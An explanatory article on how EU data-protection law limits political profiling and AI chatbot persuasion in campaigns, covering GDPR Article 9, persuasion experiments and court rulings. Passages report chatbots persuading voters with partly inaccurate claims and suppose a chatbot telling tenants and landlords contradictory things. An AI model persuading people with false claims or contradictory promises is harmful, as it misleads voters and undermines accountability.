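# Legal limits on profiling political opinion and personalized AI persuasion

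## How political data enters AI persuasion

Data-protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. In the European Union, the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives stricter protection to a few kinds of information, including political opinions, health, religion and sexual orientation.

Parties kept files on voters long before AI. The best-known misuse of such data is by Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that improperly obtained the Facebook data of millions of people and used it to target voters in the 2016 US election. Voters then mostly received advertisements. Campaigns can now use chatbots built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to talk with voters. A growing number did so before the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now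 powered by AI* (2026). Such a chatbot may use a file on the voter or only the voter's replies.

### The legal terms and the general rule

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a name, a phone number, and a note beside them reading "tenant, probably votes Green". The definition comes from Article 4 of the GDPR, which the CNPD, Luxembourg's data-protection authority, republishes in full. The same article defines "processing" to cover nearly anything done with data, from collecting it to deleting it. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and is legally responsible for the result. A firm that processes data on the controller's instructions is a processor. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, whether with a simple scoring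 formula or a neural network.

To process most personal data, a controller needs a legal ground, and its own legitimate interests may be enough. Article 9 instead prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, along with the other special categories of personal data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Several exceptions concern matters such as medicine and employment. The Spanish constitutional lawyer Ferrer Martín de Vidales (2021) identifies the ones relevant to politics in *La protección de datos personales relativos a las opiniones políticas*. The person may have given explicit consent or plainly made the opinion public. EU or national law may permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A party may also keep data on its members, former members and regular contacts, provided it does not pass the data on without consent.

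Explicit consent is a person's clear, specific statement agreeing to a particular use of special-category data. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2018) on Convention 108+, a separate data-protection treaty, excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes even from ordinary consent. Each purpose needs its own consent, so signing a petition about rents, for example, is not consent to a party scoring the signer's political opinions.

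The public-interest exception leaves a good deal to national parliaments, so the strength of the GDPR's prohibition on processing political opinions depends on the country. Under the GDPR's preamble (*Recital 56 Processing Personal Data on People's Political Opinions by Parties*, gdpr-info.eu), a country may let parties compile data on people's political opinions if its democratic system requires this and it sets appropriate safeguards. In Ireland, the Irish Statute Book's *Processing of personal data revealing political opinions for electoral activities* lets parties, candidates and elected politicians compile such data, subject to safeguards.

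The preamble gives only a general reason for including political opinion on the list, which ISW Legal's *Recital 51 Protecting Sensitive Personal Data* reproduces: some data are sensitive by nature, and processing them could create significant risks to fundamental rights. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Protection of Individuals* (2021), written for political campaigns, describe more specific harms. Someone who knows how people vote can discriminate against them, intimidate them or discourage them from voting. Knowledge of who supported the governing party can affect who gets public services. People who fear any of this may keep their views to themselves.

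Persuasion hardly figures among these reasons. The guidelines mention the manipulation of voters, but mainly as a reason for campaigns to be open about how they use data. The rule seems to have been meant to stop people from suffering for their opinions, though some people now hope it will restrain persuasive AI. It is also older than the GDPR. A Council of Europe paper on sensitive data traces the outright ban to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which replaced the more flexible wording of the original Convention 108.

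The GDPR is under revision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, including a narrower definition of personal data. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' governments rejected that change in their October 2026 negotiating position. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position. The existing text applies until the negotiations end.

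### One voter, six steps

Elena, an invented voter, is 46, rents a flat in a mid-sized European city and has never told any party how she votes. A party that promises a rent freeze wants her support.

A party starts by collecting data. According to the Council of Europe's guidelines, the usual sources include the official list of electors where the law gives parties access to it, donation records, surveys, canvassers' notes, and files from data brokers, which are firms that trade in personal information. For Elena, these sources yield an address, a phone number, and a broker's record of the magazines she reads and the tenants' association she belongs to. All of this is personal data, though none of it records a political opinion. A party can campaign by poster or broadcast without such data, but it needs Elena's number to text her.

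Then the party's software infers an opinion. Such predictions commonly use reading habits and membership of interest groups, as Privacy International's *Technology, data and elections* (2025) notes. The software produces scores, such as a 70 per cent chance that Elena favours a rent freeze and a 40 per cent chance that she will vote. This is profiling, and it results in an inferred opinion, a political view that the party attributes to Elena without her having stated it. The party cannot carry out this step without personal data, and its only alternative is to ask her.

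The score is most useful for choosing whom to contact. The party skips its certain voters and its certain opponents, and puts Elena, who is somewhere in between, on the list. It can also share the list with a social media company, which looks for other people who resemble those on it (a "lookalike audience"). The Council of Europe treats the party and the platform as joint controllers when they do this. If the party advertised online in the EU, the Political Advertising Regulation would also require each advertisement to indicate the specific audience it targeted. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Without data on individuals, the party could still contact everybody, or leaflet every street with many rented flats. That works, but the party pays for many messages to people it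 had no chance of persuading.

*AI and the Future of American Politics* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes how Push Digital Group, which works for Republican campaigns in the United States, uses AI to produce hundreds of variants of an advertisement automatically. A model can write all of those variants without any information about Elena. The party uses her personal data when it picks the variant she will see, or when it asks the model for a text addressed to a 46-year-old tenant with her reading habits.

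The use of AI to converse with voters is new. In American campaigns, a person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over once the voter answers, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that one vendor, Convos, trains its models entirely on the candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points, which are material about the candidate rather than the voter. Suppose Elena's party buys a similar system. When she replies that her landlord has raised the rent twice in a year, the chatbot talks about her rent, using only her number and her own words, without a profile.

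NPR reports that the bots also gather information on what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. Elena has now told the party in writing something close to a political opinion, and the party can use it as the starting point for collecting more data.

Most recipients never get this far. A partner at another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. These self-reported figures are hard to reconcile, since 5 per cent of 2.5 million is 125,000. Perhaps many texts went to the same people, or the firm does not count one-word answers as conversations.

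Last, the party wants to know whether the persuasion worked. It can easily count replies, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. A better test is to leave a random part of the list uncontacted and survey both groups afterwards. As long as the party can match answers to names, it holds data revealing political opinions. But it only needs an average result, which an anonymous survey could provide.

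### Microtargeting, personalization and in-conversation adaptation

The term "microtargeting" is clearer when it refers only to using data about individuals to choose who receives a political message, or which message they receive. The party microtargeted Elena when it put her on the list because of her score, though people often use the word for everything that happened to her.

Personalization means giving a persuader information about the person beyond what that person says during the conversation. If the party had put "46, tenant, probably favours a rent freeze" into the chatbot's instructions, that would have been personalization. In-conversation adaptation means adjusting to what the person says as they talk, as the chatbot did when it picked up Elena's remark about her landlord. It needs no prior profile, but it still involves personal data, because her messages are information about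 her. Adaptation can also become personalization later, if a chatbot keeps Elena's remark and uses it in a new conversation a month afterwards.

Researchers also use "personalization" to mean different things. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested three methods. The simplest added the participant's initial rating of the issue, and their written explanation of it, to the chatbot's instructions. A campaign could do this by asking a question or two at the start, without already holding data on the person. The other two methods involved training models on such answers together with nine demographic and political facts, including age, gender and party affiliation. The chatbots without personalization could still adapt to what participants typed, so the comparison measures the added effect of the extra information rather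 than the full effect of tailoring.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In that experiment, British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot that argued for a set position, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

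Suppose a thousand people rate the statement "The city should freeze rents", and the average is 50. Half of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for the freeze, while the other half serve as a control group. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 59 and the control group 51, so the effect is 59 − 51 = 8 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's average excludes the one-point rise that occurred without any persuasion. Researchers can use the initial ratings to check whether the two groups started out alike and to estimate the effect more precisely.

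An effect of 8 pp is an average, so everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved 80. It does not directly measure how many people changed sides or how they would vote. Relative figures also need care. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation with the model GPT-4o 2.94 pp more persuasive than a short written message from it, a gap they also reported as 41 per cent.

To measure what a profile adds, researchers need a third group that talks to the same chatbot after it has received their profiles. If this group averages 59.5, personalization has added 0.5 pp, or about 6 per cent of the total effect of 8.5 pp.

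Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 50 of 100 people move towards the chatbot's position when it has no profile, the odds are 50/50, or 1. If 60 of 100 do so when it has one, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5. A reader may take this to mean that 50 per cent more people were persuaded, but the number who moved rose by 20 per cent, from 50 to 60. The same ratio adds fewer people when the starting share is lower. If 5 per cent would have moved anyway, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises the figure to about 7.3 per cent. The ratio in this example reflects how many people moved, not how far, so its size cannot be compared with that of a shift in opinion measured in percentage points.

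Experiments like these test the message and the conversation. Researchers recruit and pay the participants, so the experiments don't measure the effect of choosing whom to contact, which is what the party used Elena's score for. A profile might add little once she is talking and still be the reason that anyone wrote to her. How much persuasion data-protection law could prevent by removing the political profile depends on both effects.

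## Three views of what limits on political data can achieve

Privacy organisations and data-protection authorities want to keep campaigns from obtaining political profiles, mainly to prevent manipulation. Several researchers who study AI persuasion have found that chatbots change minds mostly with arguments and facts, which campaigns can use without profiles. Parties, platforms and some governments object that limits on data make it harder for campaigns to reach the voters who would want to hear from them.

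### Restricting the data at its source

The argument for restriction goes roughly like this:

1. A campaign that knows a person's political views, habits and worries can influence that person in ways he or she does not notice.
2. Without such data the campaign cannot do this, or can do it only crudely.
3. The law already forbids most uses of data on political opinions.
4. Enforcing the law would therefore stop much manipulation before anyone writes a message.

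noyb, a European privacy organisation that files complaints with data-protection authorities, argued along these lines in 2023 against six German parties that had advertised on Facebook before the 2021 federal election. It did not object to political advertising on Facebook as such. Its complaint was that the advertisements went to people whom Facebook had picked out by evaluating their political views in the background. Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at noyb, said that data of this kind allow "large-scale manipulation of voters, as Cambridge Analytica has shown". In October 2026 the Berlin data-protection authority reprimanded four of the parties for targeting people by their presumed political opinion without explicit consent, according to Rochel (2026), in *Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig*. Those decisions are not yet final.

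The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. Its *Statement 2/2019 on the use of personal data* (2019) warned that campaigns were using predictive tools to classify people's personality, mood and "other points of leverage", and that this put at risk people's freedom to think without manipulation and their trust in elections. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, went further and recommended that the Political Advertising Regulation, then still a proposal, ban political microtargeting altogether.

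Spain's Ombudsman, a public official who can challenge statutes in court, applied the argument to AI in 2019. Parliament had just passed a law that let parties compile people's political opinions. According to the Tribunal Constitucional's summary in *Sentencia 76/2019* (2019), the Ombudsman argued that mass data processing and AI now made it possible to alter, force or divert voters' will without their knowledge. In 1999 the same court had held that a message could do this only in very extreme cases, because people vote in private and the law protects the ballot. The Ombudsman answered that two decades of technology had changed the situation, and that the legislature now had a duty to protect free voting actively. The court annulled the provision that let parties compile political opinions.

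Some researchers also think profiles make messages more persuasive. In Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, researchers argue that targeting used to take a large budget and specialist knowledge, and that generative AI has made it cheap. They expect campaigns could tailor messages to people's values, social identities and cognitive biases as well as their personalities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which AI messages tailored to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, but its review of the field describes the findings on personalization as conflicting.

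The weakest step in the argument is the claim that campaigns need the data. The Cambridge Analytica case does little to support it, because showing that the company misused data does not show that the data changed many votes. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that later research has largely debunked the claims people made for microtargeting at the time.

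"Manipulation" is also a somewhat loose term. noyb says one of the greatest dangers of microtargeting is that it can influence and change a voter's opinion, but ordinary campaigning aims to do the same. The EDPB and the Ombudsman worry more narrowly that a campaign may exploit a voter's weakness without the voter knowing that the campaign has found it.

### Reasons that do not depend on persuasion

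Most people who want to restrict political profiles would have reasons to do so even if the profiles turned out to add nothing to persuasion.

One view is that limits can protect the secrecy of political belief. The Spanish constitution protects people from having to declare their ideology. The government's lawyer argued that the 2018 law respected this because no citizen had to state an opinion. The Ombudsman replied that a party could learn a person's ideology without any declaration by combining data from many sources. The Ombudsman also objected that parties would be using people's opinions for a different purpose than the one they were expressed for. A tenant who posts an angry comment about rents under a news article is talking to the other readers. If a party files the comment, she ends up in a political database, with consequences she could not have predicted. On this reasoning, the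 party has already harmed her once it has the record, even if it never contacts her.

Another view is that limits on political data help prevent discrimination. Under Spanish data-protection law, a person's consent alone cannot justify processing data mainly to identify their ideology. The Tribunal Constitucional notes that the legislature chose this rule even though the GDPR allows explicit consent to suffice. The rule's stated purpose is to avoid discrimination. An employer or official can use a file on someone's political opinions to discriminate against them, even if the file is wrong and no campaign has ever used it.

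People may also fear being recorded. Privacy International lists a chilling effect on political participation among the risks of profiling voters. Such fear would be reasonable in Hungary. According to Tech Policy Press, a report found that Fidesz, then the ruling party, had enlarged its voter database, known as the Kubatov list, with data the state had collected to run public services. Someone who suspects this may hesitate to sign an opposition petition or give a public office a phone number.

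A party's files on voters can also leak. Privacy International warns that the databases states use to run elections are open to abuse, manipulation and theft, and party files have the same weakness. If a schoolteacher's neighbours learn from a leak that she probably supports a party they hate, nobody can undo that the way a bank can replace a stolen card number.

noyb's most distinctive argument is about contradictory promises. A party can tell tenants that it will freeze rents and tell landlords that it won't, and if each group sees only its own advertisement, neither can catch the party out. noyb reports that some German parties ran advertisements with opposing messages for different groups of voters, so that a vote for the same party appeared to be a vote for diametrically opposed policies. The damage here is to accountability. The voters may have been going to support the party anyway,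 but they cannot hold it to a promise that it also made in reverse.

Microtargeting also affects the voters who get no message. Simon Kruschinski, a political communication researcher quoted in PPC Land (2025), calls it inherently anti-democratic because it works by excluding groups and gives different voters separate information. The European Partnership for Democracy similarly describes hidden targeting as a threat to the right to information of people outside the target group (EPD, 2022). It adds that a campaign can target an opponent's less motivated supporters and try to discourage them from voting while concealing its sponsorship.

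The European Commission used posts on X in the Netherlands to promote its disputed proposal on scanning private messages. According to noyb, it excluded users interested in keywords such as "brexit", "Christian" and "Marine Le Pen". The people most likely to question the message were therefore less likely to see it. The EDPS reprimanded the Commission for this use of political data.

Data limits work best against secrecy, fear and leaks, because a party cannot misuse or lose a record it does not have. They do less to prevent contradictory promises. A chatbot could promise a rent freeze to anyone who mentions being a tenant, and reassure anyone who mentions owning flats, without a file on either. Data limits also do less to stop parties from leaving people out, since parties did this long before they had databases, by canvassing only in certain streets.

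### Persuasion that needs no profile

On one view, regulators who want to limit AI persuasion should focus on the chatbot's claims, its sponsor and the scale of its use rather than on personal data. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying arguments and information, and campaigns can supply these without data on individual voters, then restricting that data will leave most of the effect in place.

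The experiments support the first premise well. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization accounted for only about a twentieth of the chatbots' total effect. The researchers also tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and reframing an issue in moral terms. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible did. Strategies that led to more checkable claims also tended to shift opinion further.

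The researchers then checked the claims and found that 62 per cent were accurate when one version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue from information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A voter could be persuaded by two dozen claims, many of them false, in a conversation that used no profile. However, the researchers did not find that the false claims explained the persuasion. Telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect.

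Speed matters too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The AI was more persuasive, but when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had returned after extra coaching. The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it can deploy. But the restriction changed length and speed together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the facts. The experiment also did not compare chatbots with and without profiles.

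Argyle (2025) also found little evidence that AI messages customized to the recipient were much more persuasive than a single generic message. The experiment found little benefit from interaction, which conflicts with Hackenburg's results on conversation, but both found that tailoring adds little. Olejnik, who writes on privacy and security, quotes a study of voters in three countries, which concluded that the models worked by "politely providing relevant facts and evidence" rather than by sophisticated psychological manipulation. Outside politics, Yazan (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had an AI assistant argue against expert recommendations on everyday decisions. The results suggested that people tend to defer to the assistant over the expert even without tailoring.

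These findings do not show that data limits are useless. Hackenburg and colleagues say that personalization does make AI persuasion more effective, and that even small effects can matter at scale. But their warnings are about who controls the strongest training methods and how cheaply others can turn a small open model into a strong persuader. People have drawn quite different policy conclusions from the same experiments.

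Hause Lin, a co-author of the 2025 study, thinks chatbots could flip close elections. Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* proposes that Canada bring chatbots under its campaign-finance law. Parties would report their chatbots' costs, which would count towards spending limits. Users would always see a notice that they were talking to an AI, with the sponsor's name. Sponsors would also keep a written record of what the chatbot may promote and which claims it may not make, and give it to election officials on request. None of Lin's five recommendations restricts personal data.

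Simon agrees that AI's persuasiveness has little to do with microtargeting, but expects its effect on elections to stay limited. Researchers paid the participants to talk to the chatbots, whereas real voters have many other demands on their attention and tend to discount political messages. He is more worried that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will reduce trust in them.

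Neither Lin nor Simon proposes to relax data-protection law. Their work supports the conclusion that data limits miss the danger only if a profile is also of little use for deciding whom to contact, and the conversation experiments did not test that.

*Regulating Political Advertising in the EU* also doubts data-protection tools, but on legal grounds. It argues that the Political Advertising Regulation relies on outmoded data-protection principles, which make the problem of online consent harder, and leaves a loophole for unregulated political advertising. The article proposes broader supervision to identify harmful microtargeting, so it does not share the previous view's doubt about microtargeting.

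### What the limits cost

Parties need to know what voters want, and voters need to hear from the parties that might represent them. Personal data make both cheaper. If limits on using the data add enough expense or legal risk, some campaigns will say less and some intermediaries will stop carrying political messages, including messages that nobody considered manipulative. People who hold this view prefer to let parties use the data under safeguards and to punish abuse.

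Recital 56 of the GDPR allows for this argument. The Spanish legislators relied on the recital, which appears in EU Monitor's copy of the European Commission's election guidance. Defending the Spanish law, the government's lawyer said that parties guarantee political pluralism and may legitimately seek to learn electors' opinions during elections so they can form their strategy. He argued that the law improved protection, since parties had until then collected such data without specific rules. The Ombudsman pointed out that the recital covers only cases in which the democratic system "requires" such files. Knowing voters' opinions may well help a campaign, but it is harder to show that democracy cannot operate without that knowledge.

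Even the strictest regulators accept part of the objection to these limits. The EDPB opened its 2019 statement by calling engagement with voters inherent to the democratic process, because it helps parties prepare their programmes and lets citizens influence politics. The EDPS called political communication essential in the same announcement in which he asked for a ban on microtargeting. In the United States, the objection also has constitutional weight because courts protect political speech very strongly.

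Limits on targeting probably disadvantage small organisations most. For example, a tenants' group with €500 could buy 100,000 views of an online advertisement at €5 per thousand. If one adult in ten in the city rents from the landlord it is campaigning against, about 10,000 of those views would go to the landlord's tenants without targeting, compared with all 100,000 if targeting were perfect. The real advantage is smaller because targeted views may cost more and no platform targets perfectly, but the group still gets much more for its money. A large party can make up for worse targeting by spending more. It can also rely on the GDPR's exception for members and regular contacts, which does little for a party that has hardly any members yet.

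Platforms make the complaint most loudly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped accepting political, electoral and social-issue advertisements in the EU in October 2025, just before the Political Advertising Regulation applied in full. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". It also objected that the regulation would restrict how advertisers reach their audiences and leave people with less relevant content. A later notice to developers, *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025), described the resulting complexity as "untenable". According to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*, Meta also argued that issue-based campaigns widely use personalised advertisements, so limits on them might restrict people's access to information on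 political and social issues.

The effects went beyond parties to European newsrooms, which found that Meta had removed ads of theirs that touched on politics or social issues, according to CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025).

Meta has a financial interest in this debate because it sells targeted advertising. The regulation did not ban political advertisements, and Meta could have tried to keep selling them without using personal data, so some of the lost speech resulted from a business decision. But Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty seems to have had some merit. In a discussion paper for a March 2026 meeting, EDPB (2026) was still asking companies how they usually separated "permissible personalisation" from "prohibited profiling", and how they used AI to target or deliver political advertisements. By then the regulation had applied in full for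 more than five months.

Both sides also claim to defend voters' right to information. Meta says that limits on targeting will keep relevant material from people. The European Commission argued almost the opposite in the recitals of its proposal (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)731*). It described targeting as a possible threat to people's right to receive objective and pluralistic information, and to fairness and equal opportunities in elections. A targeted campaign may tell a tenant more about rents but less about what the party tells everyone else. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether she can look up the party's other messages.

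### Where the views are compatible

A person can consistently believe that parties should not keep files on voters' opinions, that a chatbot could persuade the same voters without the files, and that Meta's withdrawal hurt small campaign groups. The arguments based on secrecy and fear do not conflict with any result about persuasion. Lin's proposals are also compatible with noyb's, since a campaign could be required both to get explicit consent to use political data and to disclose its chatbot, report the cost and keep a record of the chatbot's instructions.

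noyb and Meta even share an assumption, which is that targeting does something valuable for a campaign. If it did nothing, limits on it would prevent no manipulation, but they would take nothing useful from campaigners either. Evidence that profiles add little therefore weakens the fear of manipulation and the complaint about cost together. If profiles still help campaigns find the right people, though, the complaint about lost reach survives, and so does the worry about voters left out.

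The main disagreement is over voters who have neither agreed nor objected to profiling. Under an explicit-consent rule, a party can't record their political opinions. Under the law that the Spanish government defended, a party could collect those opinions during an election, and a separate clause gave recipients of electoral messages an easy way to object. Most people never respond to a consent request or a chance to object, so the default largely decides how many voters a party can profile. Privacy International wants data-protection law to apply to parties without special exemptions. A party that needs to know its electorate will find that unacceptable, and experiments on persuasion can't settle which of them is right.

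Other parts of the disagreement do turn on questions of law and fact:

1. **Does the law protect a political opinion that a party has only inferred?** Campaigns work largely with guesses. noyb found German parties using an interest in bands popular on the right in place of a stated right-wing view. If such guesses escape the prohibition, the case for restriction loses much of its practical force.
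2. **What do constitutions allow?** A court may find that a law protects voters' opinions too weakly, as the Ombudsman argued in Spain, or that it burdens political speech too heavily. The answer can differ from one country to the next.
3. **Which AI systems do the rules reach?** Legislators had databases and paid advertisements in mind. A general-purpose assistant that discusses an election with a user may involve neither a party's file nor an advertiser.
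4. **Does anyone enforce the rules?** noyb waited more than three years for the Berlin decisions, and Germany held another federal election in the meantime. A prohibition that arrives after the vote restrains little, whatever its merits on paper.
5. **How much does personal data add to a persuasive message?** The case for looking elsewhere needs the answer to be "not much", and it needs this to hold for richer profiles than researchers have usually tested.
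6. **How much does profiling add through the choice of audience and through repeated contact?** A large effect here would support restriction even if chatbots persuade just as well without a profile. It would also raise the price that campaigns pay for the limits.
7. **Would other rules constrain AI persuasion better, and at what cost to speech?** Disclosure and spending limits can reach a chatbot that uses no profile. They also place burdens on political communication, so those who object to data limits may object to them too.

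## Whether an inferred political opinion is protected

European courts have held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers inferred political opinions as well as stated ones, but the extent of that protection is still unclear.

### How well software guesses political views

In the best-known study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel analysed the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. They reduced each person's likes to 100 numbers, based on which pages tended to be liked together, and used a statistical model to predict facts the volunteers had given about themselves. Given a random pair of one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which about 85 per cent of the time. It could also predict a trait from likes that were not explicitly about it. For example, fewer than 5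 per cent of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

The score of 0.85 means that if someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model ranks the two correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Labelling a single person is harder. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a ranking score of 0.85 corresponds to labelling about 77 per cent of each group correctly, rather than 85 per cent.

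The share of flagged names that are correct also depends on how common the opinion is. Suppose a party runs software on a list of 1,000 voters, and the software correctly classifies 77 per cent of the party's supporters and 77 per cent of everyone else. If half the voters support the party, the software flags 385 supporters and 115 others, so 77 per cent of the flagged names are correct. If only 100 support the party, it flags 77 supporters and 207 others, so 27 per cent of the flagged names are correct. Overall accuracy is 77 per cent in both cases. A program that labelled nobody a supporter would be 90 per cent accurate in the second case, but it would not identify any supporters.

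A list that is 27 per cent correct is still useful to a campaign that pays for each contact, because only 10 per cent of people picked at random would be supporters. However, the list gives most of the people on it the wrong political label.

The politics of ordinary voters are also harder to infer than those of the people researchers often test on. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2013), Cohen and Ruths found that standard methods that had scored above 90 per cent in earlier work were barely 65 per cent accurate on users who rarely discussed politics. Other data also give some indication of a person's politics. Kosinski (2021) used facial-recognition software on photographs of more than a million people, and it picked out the conservative from a liberal–conservative pair 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for human judges.

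All of these methods needed a large set of people whose politics the researchers already knew, but language models do not. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model places the user there. Political opinion was not among the eight attributes, so the 85 per cent figure does not measure how well the model guesses votes. However, current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, and a party that buys access to one does not need a training set or a statistician.

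### Data that reveal a fact indirectly

The leading case on inference came from Lithuania, where a law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but anyone could infer from it whether the official was gay. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine whether publishing such data counted as processing special-category data.

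The Court first considered the wording of Article 9, which refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" a person's sexual orientation. "Revealing" fits data from which somebody has to deduce the sensitive fact, while "concerning" suggests a closer link. The Court declined to make protection depend on that difference, partly because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" something about health. It also reasoned that the rule is meant to give stronger protection where processing could intrude seriously on private life, and that excluding indirect data would undermine this purpose. The Court therefore treated the partner's name as covered.

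The Court's formal answer mentions only sexual orientation, although the question as the Court framed it also included political opinions. The reasoning applies at least as well to political opinions, because the law protects data "revealing" them, which is an easier test to meet than the one for sexual orientation. However, a party's score for Elena gives only a probability of her political opinion, whereas a husband's name reveals a man's orientation with near certainty.

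Case C-252/21, decided in 2023, narrowed that gap. Facebook was recording its users' visits to other websites and linking them to their accounts. The Court held that the prohibition applies when such data allow a sensitive fact to be revealed. Austria's supreme court for civil cases, the Oberster Gerichtshof, later restated the ruling in *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025), saying that it makes no difference whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. A campaign therefore cannot defend a file by showing that its guesses are often wrong. In some cases a visit alone is enough for the prohibition to apply, even if the user typed nothing.

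Companies have also argued that being interested in a subject differs from holding an opinion on it. In the same case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, doubted that the distinction was relevant "or always possible", as quoted in JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*.

### Austrian Post: an opinion estimated from statistics

Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, also sold addresses to advertisers, and from 2017 it added political estimates to them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, describes how the company produced these estimates. Polling firms ran anonymous surveys that asked people about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in election advertising from particular parties. The company sorted the population into marketing groups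 by such characteristics. It used the surveys and regional election results to calculate how likely each group was to want each party's advertising. It then gave each named person their group's values for five parties, from "very low" to "very high". According to datenrecht.ch, the profiles covered about 2.2 million people.

This case is harder than Facebook's because the people in the file had not visited a party's website or liked a politician. The company knew some demographic facts about them and assumed that they resembled their group. According to a decision published on JUSLINE, the company argued that it had merely built an algorithm to calculate interest in advertising, which revealed nothing about anyone's political views.

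The data-protection authority rejected that in February 2019 and ordered the company to stop and delete the data. In November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the ban. It asked whether the data could cause the kind of harm that Article 9 exists to prevent, and found that a presumed opinion can lead to discrimination just as a real one can. It also noted that the scores came as a set, so a high value for one party and low values for the others would show which party the person seemed to favor and which they seemed to reject. The court dropped the deletion order only because the company had by then deleted the scores, apart from those it needed for litigation.

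The company appealed, arguing among other things that survey averages are not information about any individual. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof dismissed the appeal in December 2021. It held that a probability attached to a named person is personal data, whether or not the estimate is right. The civil courts had come to the same view in a separate line of cases. According to a later Verwaltungsgerichtshof decision, the Federal Administrative Court relied on a Supreme Court judgment of February 2021 when it classed the affinities as special-category data.

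As far as these rulings go, the surveys and the group averages were lawful. The company broke the law when it recorded a group's average as a named person's likely opinion. A party may still learn that renters in their forties tend to favour a rent freeze and leaflet the streets where many of them live, but under the Austrian reasoning it needs a legal exception to enter "probably favours a rent freeze" in Elena's record.

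The authority fined Austrian Post €18 million in October 2019, but a court cancelled the fine in 2020, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post*. The Federal Administrative Court later upheld a fine of €16 million, according to 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025). That fine also covered the company's use of parcel deliveries and forwarding orders to predict people's behaviour, so only part of it was for political profiling.

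People in the file have had less success in getting compensation. One man's claim reached the Court of Justice as case C-300/21, and in May 2023 the Court ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to damages (ZWP online, *DSGVO-Verstoß begründet nicht automatisch Schadensersatzanspruch*). The claimant must also have suffered damage caused by the breach, which is difficult to show for a score they never knew about.

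### The European Commission's excluded keywords

Unlike the Austrian company, which recorded its estimates, the European Commission never held a list of anyone's opinions when it advertised on X in the Netherlands. The Commission chose keywords, and X kept the advertisements away from users it associated with those keywords. Besides the terms already mentioned, the keywords included "Alternative für Deutschland", "Vox", "Giorgia Meloni" and "#Qatargate", the nickname of a bribery scandal in the European Parliament.

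noyb, which brought the complaint, acknowledged that not all of these words are directly conservative or right-wing. It argued that the choice still clearly targeted people's political views: the only reason to exclude people interested in "brexit" from such a campaign is to remove those who sympathise with Brexit. The EDPS agreed that the Commission had unlawfully used data on political views. He also treated it as a controller, although X held the data and did the sorting. An advertiser therefore cannot escape the rule by leaving the inference to the platform.

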